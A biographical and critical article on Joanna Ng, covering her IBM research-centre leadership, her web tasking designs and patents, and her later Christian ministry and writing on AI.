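# Joanna Ng: from IBM researcher and inventor to Christian writer on AI

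## Her career in outline and her years running IBM Canada's research centre

Joanna Ng is a Canadian computer scientist and inventor who worked at IBM for at least three decades and now writes and speaks about artificial intelligence from an evangelical Christian standpoint. From 2008 to 2015 she headed research at the Centre for Advanced Studies (CAS), through which IBM's software laboratory near Toronto does applied research with universities. She is an IBM Master Inventor, a title the company gives to employees who have a sustained patent record, review patent proposals and mentor other inventors.

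Readers outside the software industry are more likely to come across Ng in Christian discussions of AI. Her best-known article compares artificial superintelligence to the Tower of Babel. It ran in the magazine Christianity Today in June 2020, according to Ng's *Bio Brief*. AI and Faith, an organisation that brings religious perspectives to the ethics of AI, has listed her as an adviser since April 2022, according to its page *Joanna Ng*. In 2025 she and Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Laboratory spoke at the winter symposium of the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christians in the sciences. Church for Vancouver's *‘AI & Christianity’* reports that more than 500 people took part. The organisers' speaker notes in *ASA 2025 Winter Symposium* introduce Ng as a former IBM employee who founded a start-up.

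She came to computing more or less by accident. Her parents, a traditional Chinese couple, sent her to university to find a well-educated husband, according to a profile in Christianity Today, and she took computer science as an elective without expecting to be any good at it. Ng sets out most of what followed in the biography on her website, and an interview, AI and Faith's *Meet Joanna Ng, AI Pioneer Computer Scientist and Disciple of Jesus*, supplies the months of her time at CAS:

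- **Education (undated):** a Bachelor of Science from the University of Calgary, with a double major in computer science and psychology, and an MBA from Queen's University.
- **October 2008 to October 2015:** head of research and director of CAS at IBM Canada.
- **Late 2015:** a move to IBM's Chief Innovation Office for Cloud and Internet of Things (the "internet of things" being physical devices that share data online).
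- **2018:** departure from IBM to start an AI company.
- **June 2019:** talks on AI and faith at an evangelical forum in Manila, the start of her public work on the subject.

Accounts of how long she worked at IBM differ by about five years. AI and Faith says three decades, while Christianity Today and Salt&Light, a Christian website in Singapore, say 35 years. Counting back from 2018 puts her start in about 1988 or about 1983, though "three decades" may be a round number. Nearly all of this outline comes from Ng or from organisations she works with, but the accounts agree on her years at CAS, which matter most here.

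Her later work centres on a contrast between two ideas of what AI is for. Augmented intelligence (Ng also writes "augmented cognition") means AI built to help people think and work while a person still makes the decisions. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is a hypothetical AI that would exceed human ability in every domain. Ng was using the term "augmented intelligence" before she left IBM. In a paper she summarised on her blog, she proposed combining data from connected devices with data from companies, social media and the web, so that software could act as a personal assistant to employees.

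### The centre IBM founded in 1990

IBM set up CAS in 1990, eighteen years before Ng took it over, because ideas from university research on software were slow to reach products. Hoffnagle (1994), in the *Preface* to an *IBM Systems Journal* issue on the centre's work, described it as an applied research centre, an existing type of institution, adapted for software. North American universities, the Canadian government and IBM shared the funding. J. Slonim was then its head of research, the post Ng later held.

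Ng (2015) gives the fullest short description of the model in *CAS: A Sustainable Industrial Research Collaboration Model*. IBM and a professor would first agree on a project that could give the professor publishable results and a product group something to ship. The project had to promise a business result in the short to middle term. IBM's product groups put in development money, and federal and provincial research programmes matched it, so the company carried only part of the cost if nothing came of the work. The team then had to build a prototype to show that the idea could be implemented, and a product group could develop it further. Ng also stresses personal contact, because the arrangement depended on IBM staff and academics who had worked together long enough to trust each other.

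In one early project, researchers from several universities used three different methods to recover the design of a large, ageing software system that nobody had properly documented. They also built a way to link their tools so that the methods could be used together. Another group produced five prototypes for managing distributed computer systems, using a hospital network as the example. A company with a lot of old code would pay to have engineering problems like these solved, and academics could publish on them.

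Recruitment was the other attraction. When IBM opened a sister centre in Edmonton in the mid-2000s, its programme director, Rolf Sherlock, told ITBusiness.ca (*IBM opens Centre for Advanced Studies in Edmonton*) that joint projects let IBM and potential recruits get to know each other before either risked a job offer. In a typical project there, a graduate student worked with IBM developers or researchers. By then IBM had 15 such centres worldwide, and Toronto's was the first in Canada.

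The Toronto centre also ran a conference, CASCON, from 1991. It began as a showcase for CAS projects and grew into a general meeting on software, with papers, demonstrations and workshops. More than 1,500 people attended each year, according to *CASCONet* (Luo and Lyons, 2017), a dataset that two University of Toronto researchers built from the conference's records.

### What changed after 2008

Ng arrived as cloud computing, mobile computing, social media, large-scale data analysis and the internet of things were starting to matter commercially. In a 2015 paper written for CASCON's 25th anniversary, as she was leaving, she describes the response as a change of model from "applied research transfer" to "industrial research collaboration and partnership". IBM would bring its customers' problems and its own business priorities to the academics at the start, and these would shape the research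 agenda. The change was probably smaller than the two labels suggest. Ng lists choosing the research agenda jointly among the founding principles, and Hoffnagle had already written in 1994 about researchers solving problems that came up when people used new technology.

In November 2008 CAS opened a Technology Incubation Lab, which turned research results into prototypes with code close to product quality. Ng reasoned that a working program product managers could try out might persuade them when a design on paper would not. Government funding for postdoctoral researchers in industry kept the cost down. The lab opened only a month after she took the post, so some of the planning may have predated her.

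From 2009, CAS grouped its projects under eight technology themes and three industry solutions. Staff could look across all the projects on a subject such as cloud computing, find gaps, and turn them into the next round of research questions. Ng credits this approach with producing "High Scale, Low Touch", a component of IBM's cloud products that managed cloud systems automatically. She also remarks that in early 2015 IBM reorganised into business units along the same lines as CAS's 2009 grouping. She does not claim that the grouping led to IBM's reorganisation, which would be hard to show because every large computing company was reorganising around cloud and data in those years.

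CAS research staff, who had been coordinators, now also managed the project groups, designed prototypes and led the incubation lab's work on them.

In 2013 CASCON added a track for position papers, short arguments about where a technology was heading, written before there were validated results. Ng thanks four professors, from Queen's, Alberta and Victoria, for starting it. It later became the Emerging Technology Track, and Luo and Lyons record a track of that name from 2013.

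### The four P metrics

The reform Ng gives most weight to is a way of measuring CAS's output. Budgets were tightening every year, she writes, and CAS had to show IBM what it was getting for its money. She decided to count patents filed, publications and their citations, prototypes built, and instances of "productization", meaning the adoption of a result into something IBM could sell. People inside the centre called this the 4P model.

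She explained the thinking in *The Four Languages of Innovation*, dated 27 February 2013 and last edited in April 2015. Each P is a "language" for a different audience. Patent claims define what the company owns. Publications present results to other scientists, who can check them and build on them. Prototypes let customers and product managers try the invention, and productization makes the case to executives in terms of who will buy it and why. In her example of speaking the wrong language, a researcher shows a product executive a journal article about a new algorithm for passing event messages between programs. The executive wants to know which customer problem it solves and loses interest, so a good idea is dropped for reasons unrelated to its merit.

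Two of the four, patenting and publishing, can conflict. Professors and students need to publish, but the company can lose its rights to an invention that is published before it files for a patent. Ng required patenting to come first. Staff screened papers for anything worth protecting, and IBM filed early so that the academics did not have to wait long. By her own figures (below), CAS filed about one patent for every seven or eight publications, so most papers probably needed no patent filing before publication.

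### Whether the metrics explain the growth

Ng reports that CAS research produced ten publications in 2007, the year before she took over. The number peaked at 154 in 2012 and then averaged about ninety a year. She calls the rise "exponential" and says it began when the metrics were established. She writes that patents had not been a focus before the metrics, and that the centre had filed about twelve a year since 2012.

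Her own dates do not fit that explanation. According to the 2015 paper, the metrics had been in place "since 2013", and the document defining them dates from that February. Publications had already peaked in 2012. After CAS adopted the metrics, output ran about 40 per cent below the peak, though still at nine times the 2007 level. The patent figure does not fit either, because the steady twelve a year also began in 2012.

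The scheme may have run informally before anyone wrote it down, as often happens, and the remark about patents suggests that CAS may have been counting them by 2012. But even a start early in 2012 would leave most of the period from 2007 to 2012 unexplained. Ng's paper gives no figures for the years in between, so it doesn't show whether publications rose steadily or jumped at the end, and two points are not enough to call the growth exponential.

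Other causes are at least as plausible. The incubation lab and the themed project groups date from 2008 and 2009, early enough to have contributed to a peak in 2012. Outside money may also have helped. The University of Toronto's *IBM Partnership* describes a large research computing consortium that IBM and its academic partners set up in southern Ontario in the early 2010s, but does not connect it to the CAS totals. CAS may also have counted publications more carefully, or more generously, once it began reporting them. Ng does not define what counted as a CAS publication in either year.

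She gives totals for only two of the four Ps in her paper. She names several prototypes and inventions, including web tasking (a way for ordinary users to automate chores across websites), but gives no count of prototypes, productizations or citations. She had written in *The Four Languages of Innovation* that the ultimate proof of business value is a customer's decision to buy. By that standard, the number of productizations would matter most.

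All of this is Ng's own account of her time as director, written for an anniversary and addressed to people she had worked with. The closest thing to an outside check is the CASCON dataset. Luo and Lyons counted 846 papers at the conference between 1991 and 2016 and found that the yearly number at the main conference was fairly stable from 1997 onwards. The extra papers that raised the CAS total from ten to 154 must therefore have appeared mostly elsewhere. The starting figure also looks odd, because CASCON published about 33 papers a year on average, more than three times the ten that Ng reports for the whole of CAS in 2007. The conference took papers from outside the centre, so the two numbers can both be right, but only if she counted narrowly that year.

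The papers' subject matter reflects better on her tenure. Luo and Lyons sorted the papers by the words in their titles and found more work on cloud computing and web services from 2008, the year she arrived and named cloud as a priority. But the whole field was moving the same way, and they attributed the rise to general interest in the cloud. There were more workshops between 2000 and 2010 than before or afterwards, so their number fell in the second half of her tenure.

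Even this check is not fully independent. Kelly Lyons had co-written IBM's overview of CAS in 1997. *The evolution of the CASCON community* (Hayat and Lyons, 2010), an earlier study of the conference's authors, appeared in proceedings that Ng co-edited. Lyons also took part in a project, with IBM Canada as partner, to study how well the CAS network turned collaboration into innovation. According to the project description published by Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that funds research placements, the question of when and why such networks work is still "very much open". An evaluation by someone with no tie to IBM, with yearly figures for all four Ps, would be more useful than any of these, but none seems to exist.

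Her categories for counting results stayed in use after she left. In about 2021 the University of Toronto summed up five years of its projects with CAS, involving ten research teams, as 47 papers, 5 disclosures (presumably of inventions, the first step towards a patent), 12 prototypes and 2 productizations, or results that went into products. These are her four categories almost word for word, and they include, for this one university, the two totals missing from her 2015 paper. CASCON has also continued since her tenure, though it is no longer only IBM's. The IEEE Computer Society and a Canadian computer science association now co-sponsor it, according to CASCON's page for the November 2026 meeting at York University. In the 2025 IEEE proceedings, its name stands for Collaborative Advances in Software and Computing.

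Ng had left CAS by November 2015. In her blog post *Pushing Innovations to a New Level*, she wrote that she would miss the CAS community and that her new job was to find ways for IBM's business customers to make money from the cloud, connected devices and "cognitive computing", IBM's name at the time for much of what it now sells as AI.

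## Her research on web tasking, her patents and the Master Inventor title

Much of Ng's own research at CAS was on web tasking, her plan to let people with no programming skills automate online chores. It grew out of two earlier research programmes that she organised with university colleagues. At least one of her patents covers a small version of it.

### From the Smart Internet to web tasking

The Smart Internet programme, which held a workshop at CASCON in 2009, aimed for a web that would automatically gather data and services around each user's goals. Its organisers collected the results in a book, *The Smart Internet* (2010). According to *Proceedings First Symposium on the Personal Web* (2010), Ng proposed the next stage, the Personal Web, in which users would gather the data and services themselves and decide what belonged together.

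People could already combine web services into "mashups", but Ng objected in her keynote paper that the tools required programming skill. Even with the versions built from on-screen widgets, users had to understand loops and data flow. She saw more promise in Facebook's Like button, which had just spread to other websites. With one click, someone who knew nothing about programming could add an item from an outside site, such as a film, to their Facebook page.

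The symposium's chairs planned a book of extended papers, which Springer published three years later as *The Personal Web* (Chignell, Cordy and colleagues, 2013). Ng was one of its five editors and wrote its opening chapter. She had also been one of the first book's four editors, though AI and Faith calls her the co-author of both.

Both programmes were mostly about bringing information to the user. In *Going Beyond Web Browsing to Web Tasking*, Ng and Lau (2013) turned to helping users complete tasks. They argued that browsing typically only reads from a website, while a task follows a sequence of steps towards a goal and changes something along the way. They wanted users to set the conditions in advance and leave a machine to carry out the steps later, which would make users "supervisors" of the web instead of its "operators".

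### The trouble with apps

Ng's 2015 position paper *Task as a Service* contains the fullest version of the design. She objects that an app's programmer decides which online services it uses and in what order, with a generic user in mind, so someone with an unusual need has to hope a suitable app exists. One of her examples is a shopper who wants to order an "iWatch" only once he has lost twenty pounds and only if his Visa spending for the month is under $2,000. Another is an emergency room doctor who wants to monitor a patient for a particular combination of vital signs. The doctor could learn to program, but writing and deploying code in an emergency room is impractical.

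Ng compares this with cars. If driving required a car engineer's skill, the public would have no cars. Engineers avoided that by giving drivers a steering wheel and an ignition, which they can use without knowing how the engine works. She asks what the equivalent controls would be for software.

A steering wheel controls one machine from one manufacturer, but a web task may depend on half a dozen companies that have no agreements with one another. Most of her design deals with this difficulty, which the analogy leaves out.

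### How the design works

Users have three controls: actions to perform, conditions that must be true first, and schedules that set when the task runs. They combine these by "scribbling", Ng's word for either typing the task in ordinary language or snapping widgets together like a jigsaw puzzle. They do this in the Web Tasker, her counterpart to the web browser.

To work together, services all need descriptions in the same format. Ng calls such a description a BOTbit, "a bit of resource for the web roBOT", and compares it to HTML, the common format that lets any browser display any page. A BOTbit contains an icon, a label, attributes that a condition can test, and the actions the service offers.

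For the actions, she adapted REST (representational state transfer), the design principles behind much of the web. Under REST, a server sends a representation of a resource's current data. In her version, REAST (representational action-state transfer), the representation covers what someone can do with the resource, chiefly create, read, update or delete it. A weather BOTbit would offer "read", so a user could schedule a forecast for every morning. It would also have a status attribute, so another user could ask the system to notify friends when the status is "rainy".

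Her most detailed example is a task that runs every day at 6 a.m. If IBM's stock is above $180 and the US exchange rate is below 89 cents, it posts "stock doing good" on Facebook, then tweets, then notifies colleagues. She uses it to show what existing products could not do and doesn't take it through her own system, but her description of the parts is full enough to do so:

1. Developers prepare BOTbits for the stock price, the exchange rate, Facebook, Twitter and the messaging service. The stock BOTbit has a price attribute, and the Facebook one offers an action for creating a post.
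2. In the Web Tasker, the user picks the Facebook action and places a schedule for 6 a.m. next to it. The schedule governs the whole sequence, so it goes beside the first action.
3. The user attaches the two conditions to the action. The system generates the form for each one from the BOTbit's attributes, so the user only fills in "above $180" and "below 89 cents".
4. The user adds the tweet and the notification. Behind the widgets, links of the kind that connect web pages chain the three actions together.
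5. The user submits the scribble, and a program called the Web Interaction Server checks the conditions each morning and carries out the actions.

Conditions belong to individual actions, and Ng doesn't explain whether the tweet still goes out when the conditions on the Facebook post fail. The user might have to attach both conditions to all three actions, the kind of requirement that confuses people who don't program.

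Ng wanted cloud companies to offer all this as a new layer, "Task as a Service", on top of the computing power, development platforms and finished software they already sold. It would include billing, a library of BOTbits and a community where users could share scribbles. A third party would oversee the BOTbits so users could trust services from companies they didn't know.

### Her objections to IFTTT and Zapier

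Two popular start-ups, IFTTT and Zapier, already let people link a condition to an action. Ng credits them with dropping programming as the model altogether. She is more critical of Node-RED, a visual tool available on IBM's own cloud platform, because its building blocks had names like "WebSocket" and "mqtt" that meant nothing to ordinary users.

Her most concrete objection to the two start-ups, as they stood in 2015, was that their template allowed only one condition and one action, while the 6 a.m. task needs several of each. She also objected that their formats were proprietary or depended on the vendor's own scripting, and that outside developers had no open interface to build on. Users had a different experience at every site they connected. Both companies had set out to link apps to each other and had not designed for the web as a whole.

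A vendor could lift the limit of one condition and one action without adopting anything like BOTbit. Ng cites the "overwhelming" user response to these two companies as proof that people want this kind of control, but they won that response with closed formats, which makes it harder to use them to argue for an open standard.

### What came of it

*Task as a Service* contains no user study and no measurements. Ng mentions an implementation, but leaves testing with users to future work, along with debugging, trust, privacy and security. That is a large omission for a design meant to be easy for average users. In 2010 the symposium's chairs had expected to put a public version of the Personal Web in IBM's cloud and study how people used it, but the 2015 paper reports no data from any such trial.

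The idea attracted some academic work, mostly among people who already worked with CAS. Workshops on "personalized web tasking" took place in 2013 and 2014, and Ng published with university researchers on related problems such as filling in web forms automatically. No outside company seems to have adopted BOTbit or REAST. Web tasking's Wikipedia entry isn't evidence that anyone else took up the term, because Ng's *Publications* lists the entry among her own writings.

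Ng later told AI and Faith that she had been "guilty many times of creating technologies looking for a problem". That seems too harsh for web tasking, which addressed a real problem. The design probably failed to spread because websites had little reason to publish BOTbits until people were using the system, and people could do little with it until websites had published some. Her proposed tool for converting existing programming interfaces into BOTbits would have helped, but somebody would still have had to do the conversion and keep the results up to date.

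By 2026 OpenAI was selling something close to what she had wanted, though built differently. ChatGPT Work can sign in to password-protected websites and finish a task there, according to The News International's *ChatGPT Work can log into websites to complete tasks for you* (2026). It can also fill in forms and send messages in a user's open browser tabs, as Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*. Even free accounts can schedule tasks, and paying users can have a prompt run when something happens in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*.

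A user could now type the 6 a.m. task as a sentence or two, much as Ng imagined people scribbling by text. The AI works with pages and buttons made for human visitors, so no one has to write a BOTbit first. She had called a universal description of web resources pivotal, but it has turned out to be unnecessary for everyday tasks. Her approach still has one advantage, since a user can read the exact conditions of a scribble and expect the same behaviour every morning, while an AI model has to interpret the request each time. One of her complaints about IFTTT also still partly applies, because only services that OpenAI has chosen to connect can set off a prompt.

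### A patent on conditional orders

In September 2011, before Ng and Lau introduced the term "web tasking", IBM applied for a patent on a narrower version of the idea. *Universal user interaction module for web transactions with user controlled conditions* (Lau, Li and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to place an online order that goes through only when the buyer's conditions hold. Ng is one of the four inventors.

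At the time, a shopper waiting for a lower price could add a product to a watch list and get a notification, but then had to go back and buy the product before the price changed again. Under the patented method, the shopper clicks "order" and the system checks the billing and shipping details it already has against the data the order requires. It asks only for what is missing, including any conditions. In the inventors' example, a camera costs $829.99 and the shopper will buy it for less than $800. The system stores the order and places it once the price falls. The shopper can also set a date, repeat the order at regular intervals, or ask to confirm before the purchase goes through.

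Developers can add a new kind of condition, such as a 52-week low, by changing the list of required data, and the form then updates automatically. Ng used the same method four years later to generate forms for conditions from BOTbit attributes.

The patent's legal protection is narrower than this description. Its main claim covers an order that has conditions, a future start date and a repeat frequency, and that the system places without further action from the buyer. The claim would not cover a single purchase triggered by a price drop.

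### A patent on recognising devices by their habits

US patent 10,623,389, from April 2020, is part of her later work on the internet of things. Ng and four colleagues wanted a way for one connected device to decide whether to trust another. RPX's *Authenticating a device based on communication patterns in a group of devices* reproduces the claims. The system stores normal patterns of communication: which devices talk to each other, what kind of message they send, when, for how long and how often. When a device makes contact, the system compares its message with these patterns. If the message fits one, the system replies and scores the device on how close the match was; otherwise, it flags the message as an anomaly. When the same device makes contact again, the system replies if the device's score is above a set threshold.

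The description in Justia's copy of a later patent with the same title uses terms from social networks. A thermostat, a light control and a heating unit that keep one room comfortable are "family". Thermostats in different households, which might warn each other of an attack, are "acquaintances". "Enemies" and "rogues" are at the bottom of the scale. A new device has no past pattern to match, so the receiving device can judge it by its reputation among devices the receiving device already trusts. The system can also detect that an intruder has taken over a known device if that device starts to send much more or much less data than usual, though an intruder who kept to the device's usual pattern would be harder to catch.

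The scoring is not entirely consistent. In the claims, a high score means a close match and triggers a reply, but in one passage of the description, the score is the sum of the differences between two patterns, and a high score means a mismatch. Neither text includes test results, though patent law doesn't generally require them.

### How many patents

Published counts of Ng's patents vary. Christianity Today gives 44, while Salt&Light and her interview with AI and Faith give 45. Her biography from late 2023 gives 49, and AI and Faith's profile of her as an adviser gives "over 50". The figure of 44 dates back to at least September 2017, the date of the summary in Ng's *Patents Issued*, so some of the differences come from sources repeating old numbers.

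Ng also counts patents on the same invention separately when they come from different countries. A patent applies only in the territory of the office that grants it, so a company that wants protection in fifteen countries usually ends up with fifteen patents on one invention. A method for passing session information out of a web portal accounts for fifteen of Ng's patents. Nine of these are from European countries and probably go back to a single European application, whereas for another invention she counts "Europe" once. The grants she itemises add up to 40, on ten inventions, and only 11 of them are from the United States.

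Repeat filings raise the number further. US law allows a "continuation", a new application that reuses an earlier description with different claims, and each one granted counts as another patent. The camera patent above is a continuation, and three US patents have its title, most recently number 9,299,101 from March 2016. Childress, Gupta and colleagues (2021) received a successor to the device patent in August 2021, about three years after Ng left IBM.

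The website Patent Leaderboard publishes yearly lists of her US patents under the title *Joanna W. Ng*, which can be used to update her count. The lists include five patents from 2016 and 2017 that she didn't itemise, three more from 2019 and six from 2020. Adding these and the successor to the device patent to her 40 gives 55 patents by August 2021, about 26 of them American. "Over 50" is therefore correct by Ng's own method, and her figure of 49 in 2023 looks too low. The 55 patents cover roughly seventeen different inventions, which is the better guide to how many things she helped to invent.

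IBM owns the patents that name it as assignee, including the camera patent and the later device patent. They list Ng as an inventor. Salt&Light compares her record with the share of patent owners who are women, under 4 per cent, which is the wrong comparison for an employee whose company owns the rights. Christianity Today uses the share of patents that name a woman as sole inventor, also 4 per cent. That doesn't fit either, because every patent on the Leaderboard lists for 2011, 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020 names at least one co-inventor.

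### Whether they are AI patents

The titles of Ng's patents don't support AI and Faith's claim that the "pioneering AI researcher" holds over 50 patents "in the field". Five of her roughly seventeen inventions concern web portals, pages that show several applications side by side in panels called portlets. These five account for 34 of the 55 patents because IBM patented them in many countries. Other titles cover shopping by text message, private cloud services, a graphical modelling tool and the sharing of anonymous data between devices.

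Two inventions are clearly closer to AI. One is "Predictive analysis by example", and the other is a method for answering data requests written in a restricted form of natural language. A generous count could also include a system that controls access to files with an ontology (a formal map of concepts, a technique with roots in older AI research) and the device patent, which covers detecting unusual patterns. That would make four of about seventeen. A patent can use an AI method without mentioning it in the title, so the true number may be a little higher, but most of her patents are about making web software easier to use and connect.

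### What a Master Inventor does

Ng told AI and Faith that being a Master Inventor requires more than a steady patent record, reviewing and mentoring. She said the patents should have high business value and contain technological breakthroughs, and that holders of the title also help IBM's lawyers, including in litigation. Ng sat on two of the company's patent review boards. She said the title had never been a career goal, and she credits prayer with a part in the inventions behind it.

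IBM's *Master Inventor*, the company's description of the badge, largely matches her account. A nominee must have taken part in inventions and been active in areas such as mentoring, developing colleagues' ideas or advising patent lawyers. The criteria vary between divisions. They include a significant number of US patents but don't mention breakthroughs. Salt&Light reports that Ng received the title for pioneering work in fields including AI and cybersecurity, but under IBM's criteria the title recognises patents and service to the patent programme in any field.

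IBM's Master Inventors vary widely in how many patents they produce. Daly profiles Kangguo Cheng in *IBM's Masters of Invention*, a semiconductor engineer named on nearly 2,000 US patents, 337 of them from 2019. Cheng estimates that up to 70 per cent of an inventor's work never reaches a product.

IBM seems to award the Master Inventor title more for the value of an inventor's patents than for their number. In *IBM Master Inventor*, Modha (2007) quotes the citation for his own title, according to which IBM invites inventors based on the value to the company of their US patents from the previous three years. If IBM applied the same rule to Ng, the fourteen foreign patents on her session-information method would have done little to earn her the title.

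## After IBM: a company, a ministry and the road to AI and Faith

When Ng left IBM in 2018, she started a company in Markham, just outside Toronto. It appears as Devarim Design on her website and in her interview with AI and Faith, but as Devarim Research in her adviser profile on AI and Faith. Devarim is the Hebrew name for the Book of Deuteronomy and means "words".

Ng wanted to build assistants that act without being asked, unlike Alexa and Siri, which wait for a question, according to a February 2020 profile in Christianity Today. In her example, Alexa helps health workers with large caseloads by monitoring patients' vital signs and ranking the workers' tasks by priority. The emergency room doctor in her web tasking paper chose which vital signs mattered, but this assistant would have to rank the patients itself. A busy nurse would find that more useful, but would also find it harder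 to notice when the software ranks them wrongly.

By the time ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Ng was calling the idea "AI for Me". She explained it soon afterwards on a Beatrice Institute podcast (*Transcript for episode 73*). Most apps are "AI for everyone", she said, because they run general algorithms on public data and treat every user alike. AI for Me would work on one person's own data and take over some of the mental effort that person spends on things they care about. The idea addresses her old complaint about apps written for a generic user, with AI doing the tailoring that web tasking had left to the user.

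Ng said the benefit could be measured by comparing how people do with and without the assistant. She called the improvement the "augmentation factor", or A+. She gave no value for it and didn't specify what she would measure. The choice of measure matters because an assistant could easily make a nurse faster but less accurate.

Devarim does not appear to have released a product. Ng names no product, customer or investor on her site, and there seems to be no product announcement elsewhere. The podcast's host said that Ng was preparing patent applications for her new work. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so one filed in 2023 should be public by now, but none in Devarim's name is known. She may have had private clients, or filed under another name. Ng has also spoken as Devarim's founder, including at events with no religious purpose. WhatsYourTech.ca's *Challenging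 the Stereotypes, Building an Ecosystem for Women in IP* shows her in that role on an Ontario Centre of Innovation panel about women and intellectual property.

### From Manila to Christianity Today

Ng began her religious speaking in June 2019 at the Global Workplace Forum in Manila, run by the Lausanne Movement, a worldwide evangelical network devoted to spreading Christianity. By her own account, she gave two talks to the forum's media and technology group. One was "Redeeming AI for God's Kingdom", and the other was about using mobile and social computing for the Great Commission, Jesus's instruction to make disciples of all nations. She also sat on a panel about AI at work.

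Christianity Today, which profiled her as one of twelve Christian women in science, summarized her message in Manila: AI is nothing to fear, but people should use it wisely. Four months later the magazine published her much sharper essay against the pursuit of superintelligence. In an interview that Salt&Light excerpted around June 2021, she told Alpha Asia Pacific that she had wanted to write the essay for five or six years, so she hadn't changed her mind between the two pieces. She had the idea by about 2015, when she was still at IBM.

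In her biography, Ng dates the profile to February 2022. She probably confused it with a second Christianity Today article about her, which seems to be from 2022 and dates the profile to 2020. The second article is part of the magazine's fundraising. Ng had recently become a "Sustaining Partner", and much of the article is about why she supports the magazine. It is still the fullest account of why she started her ministry, but whoever wrote it had little reason to question her.

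### Prayer and patents

Ng's interview with AI and Faith came next. It is undated, but she mentions that her essay appeared "last June", so it is from the second half of 2020 or the first half of 2021. Asked how her faith affects her work, she said she mixes working with praying and waiting on God. She said she receives images, ideas and unusual angles on a problem that she knows are outside her normal way of thinking, and that these contributed "in a very significant way" to her patents.

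Ng told the Beatrice Institute that she began patenting because of a mobile commerce product she had ready to ship at IBM. A senior executive stopped it because nobody had patented what was new in it. He feared that a competitor could later patent the same features and demand royalties from IBM. Ng was furious, but the team filed eight patents on the product, and she said more followed.

The two accounts are compatible. She filed because of company policy, and she believes some of the ideas came through prayer. She recognises those ideas by how foreign they feel. In the Salt&Light excerpt she describes thoughts too clever to be her own, and says she tries to follow the biblical Daniel, who credited God with his interpretation of a king's dream. She can also sometimes see the entire code for an AI system in her mind.

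Many inventors with no religion have had a solution arrive suddenly, as if from someone else, so the feeling doesn't show where an idea came from. Ng doesn't identify any patent that began this way, and she shares many of her patents with co-inventors, who may remember the work differently. But when she told Christianity Today that the patents are her "testimony" of "co-creating with God", she was describing what the work means to her, not trying to prove anything to sceptics.

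Ng told AI and Faith that IBM had owned the "why" and "what" of her work, and that after leaving she decided both with God. Her way of working stayed the same.

### Who should own personal data

That issue of AI and Faith's newsletter was about privacy, and the interviewer asked whether there was something spiritual in owning the information that defines us. Ng disagreed that data defines people. She said it records their behaviour, which shows what they are like inside. Her example is a married pastor who says he loves Jesus with all his heart, but whose data shows he is active on several dating sites.

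She still regards personal data as "an extension of an individual", and concludes that human dignity gives each person a right to own and control it. This conclusion needs more argument than she gives. The pastor's messages are also data about the people he wrote to, and a bank has to keep a record of a loan even if the borrower objects. Ownership also normally includes the right to sell, and Ng looks forward to people realising the market value of their private data. But someone who took the dignity argument seriously might want to ban such sales, as most countries ban the sale of kidneys.

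Her target was the business model of Google and Facebook, which offer free services and make money from advertising based on what they learn about users. She expected three developments to break it:

- Governments in the US, the EU and Australia wanted to curb the tech monopolies.
- Connected devices, 5G and blockchains (shared records that no single company controls) would bring healthcare and personal finance onto internet platforms, and asking people to surrender data that sensitive would be "too much to ask".
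- Personal online data stores, or "pods", would let people keep their own data and decide who could use it. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, was promoting this approach.

Once these came together, she said, the end of the giants' dominance was "only a matter of time". She called the existing system Web 1.0 and its replacement Web 2.0. By the podcast she had switched to the usual numbering, in which Web 2.0 is the era of big platforms and Web3 is the decentralised web meant to succeed it. She also said that her 2010 and 2013 books had already raised the question of why users had no control over their data.

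Ng's forecast has not come true as of late 2026, though it can't strictly have failed because she gave no date. She was closest to right about governments. Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to let users take their data elsewhere and to get consent before combining it across services. In August 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. But a year later the same judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and in November 2025 another judge rejected the US government's monopoly case against Meta, Facebook's owner. Both companies are still very large and still get most of their money from advertising.

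Ng was counting on pods and blockchains, but few people use pods, and blockchains haven't replaced the big platforms in healthcare or banking. The weakest part of her forecast was probably the assumption that people would balk at handing over sensitive data. ChatGPT's Gmail triggers come close to the unprompted assistant she described in 2020. Their users pay, so they aren't quite the "product" she had in mind, but they give a large company access to their private correspondence because the service is useful. AI for Me has more or less arrived without the change in ownership she expected.

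### KOE and *Being Christian 2.0*

By the time of that interview, Ng had also founded a ministry, KOE (Kingdom On Earth), beginning with a group for technologists called tech.koe. Her reasons go back to her early years in the industry. According to Christianity Today, the churches she grew up in treated ordinary work as "secular" and expected people who loved God to leave it for full-time ministry. She believed God had called her to technology and felt that other Christians didn't accept this. She prayed for a mentor, a woman who loved both Jesus and technology, and over the years came to think she should be that mentor for others.

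She borrows a figure from Michael Oh, the head of the Lausanne Movement: about 1 per cent of Christians work full-time in ministry, with a team to support them, while the other 99 per cent are on their own at work. Ng adds a verse from Revelation that describes Christians as priests, and concludes that the 99 per cent are priests in their workplaces. Protestants have taught something like this since Luther, but she complains that churches don't act on it. When church leaders tell her that their biggest problem is finding volunteers, she disagrees and says a church should be training its members for their work outside it.

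On the podcast, Ng said KOE aims to "awaken, equip and support" such people. As an example, she said 40,000 tech workers had lost their jobs in one recent week. Many were in a Christian prayer group for tech workers, and she thought colleagues who knew the industry's culture could help them better than a pastor could. She wanted similar groups for lawyers and people in finance. She hasn't published membership figures, so it is hard to tell how far KOE has grown beyond her own circle.

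*Being Christian 2.0*, the 384-page first book in a planned KOE series, came out in October 2022. The description from Menrva Books is aimed at churchgoers worn out by volunteering and shaken by the moral failures of well-known Christian leaders. The title comes from software, where a new whole number marks a redesign rather than a small fix. Ng told the Beatrice Institute that in version 1.0 of her own faith she relied on effort and volunteered constantly until she burned out, while version 2.0 meant relying on God's power. In the dedication, she warns readers that version 1 "is no longer supported". The book is about Christian living, and AI is mainly part of the author's background.

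### Adviser and conference speaker

AI and Faith made Ng an adviser in April 2022, six months before the book came out. The organisation says it recruits experts from business, ethics, theology and technology. It also says it is open to different religions, though most of its experts are Christians and many are evangelicals. Ng was an obvious choice because she was an evangelical with three decades at IBM.

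Ng doesn't seem to have written for AI and Faith under her own name. Its site has the interview with her and the short profile of her as an adviser. Yuriko Ryan, a bioethicist on its editorial board, wrote *Divine Will is Superior to AI*, the site's report on Ng's January 2025 symposium talk. Ng may do more there in private, but the profile doesn't describe what advisers do.

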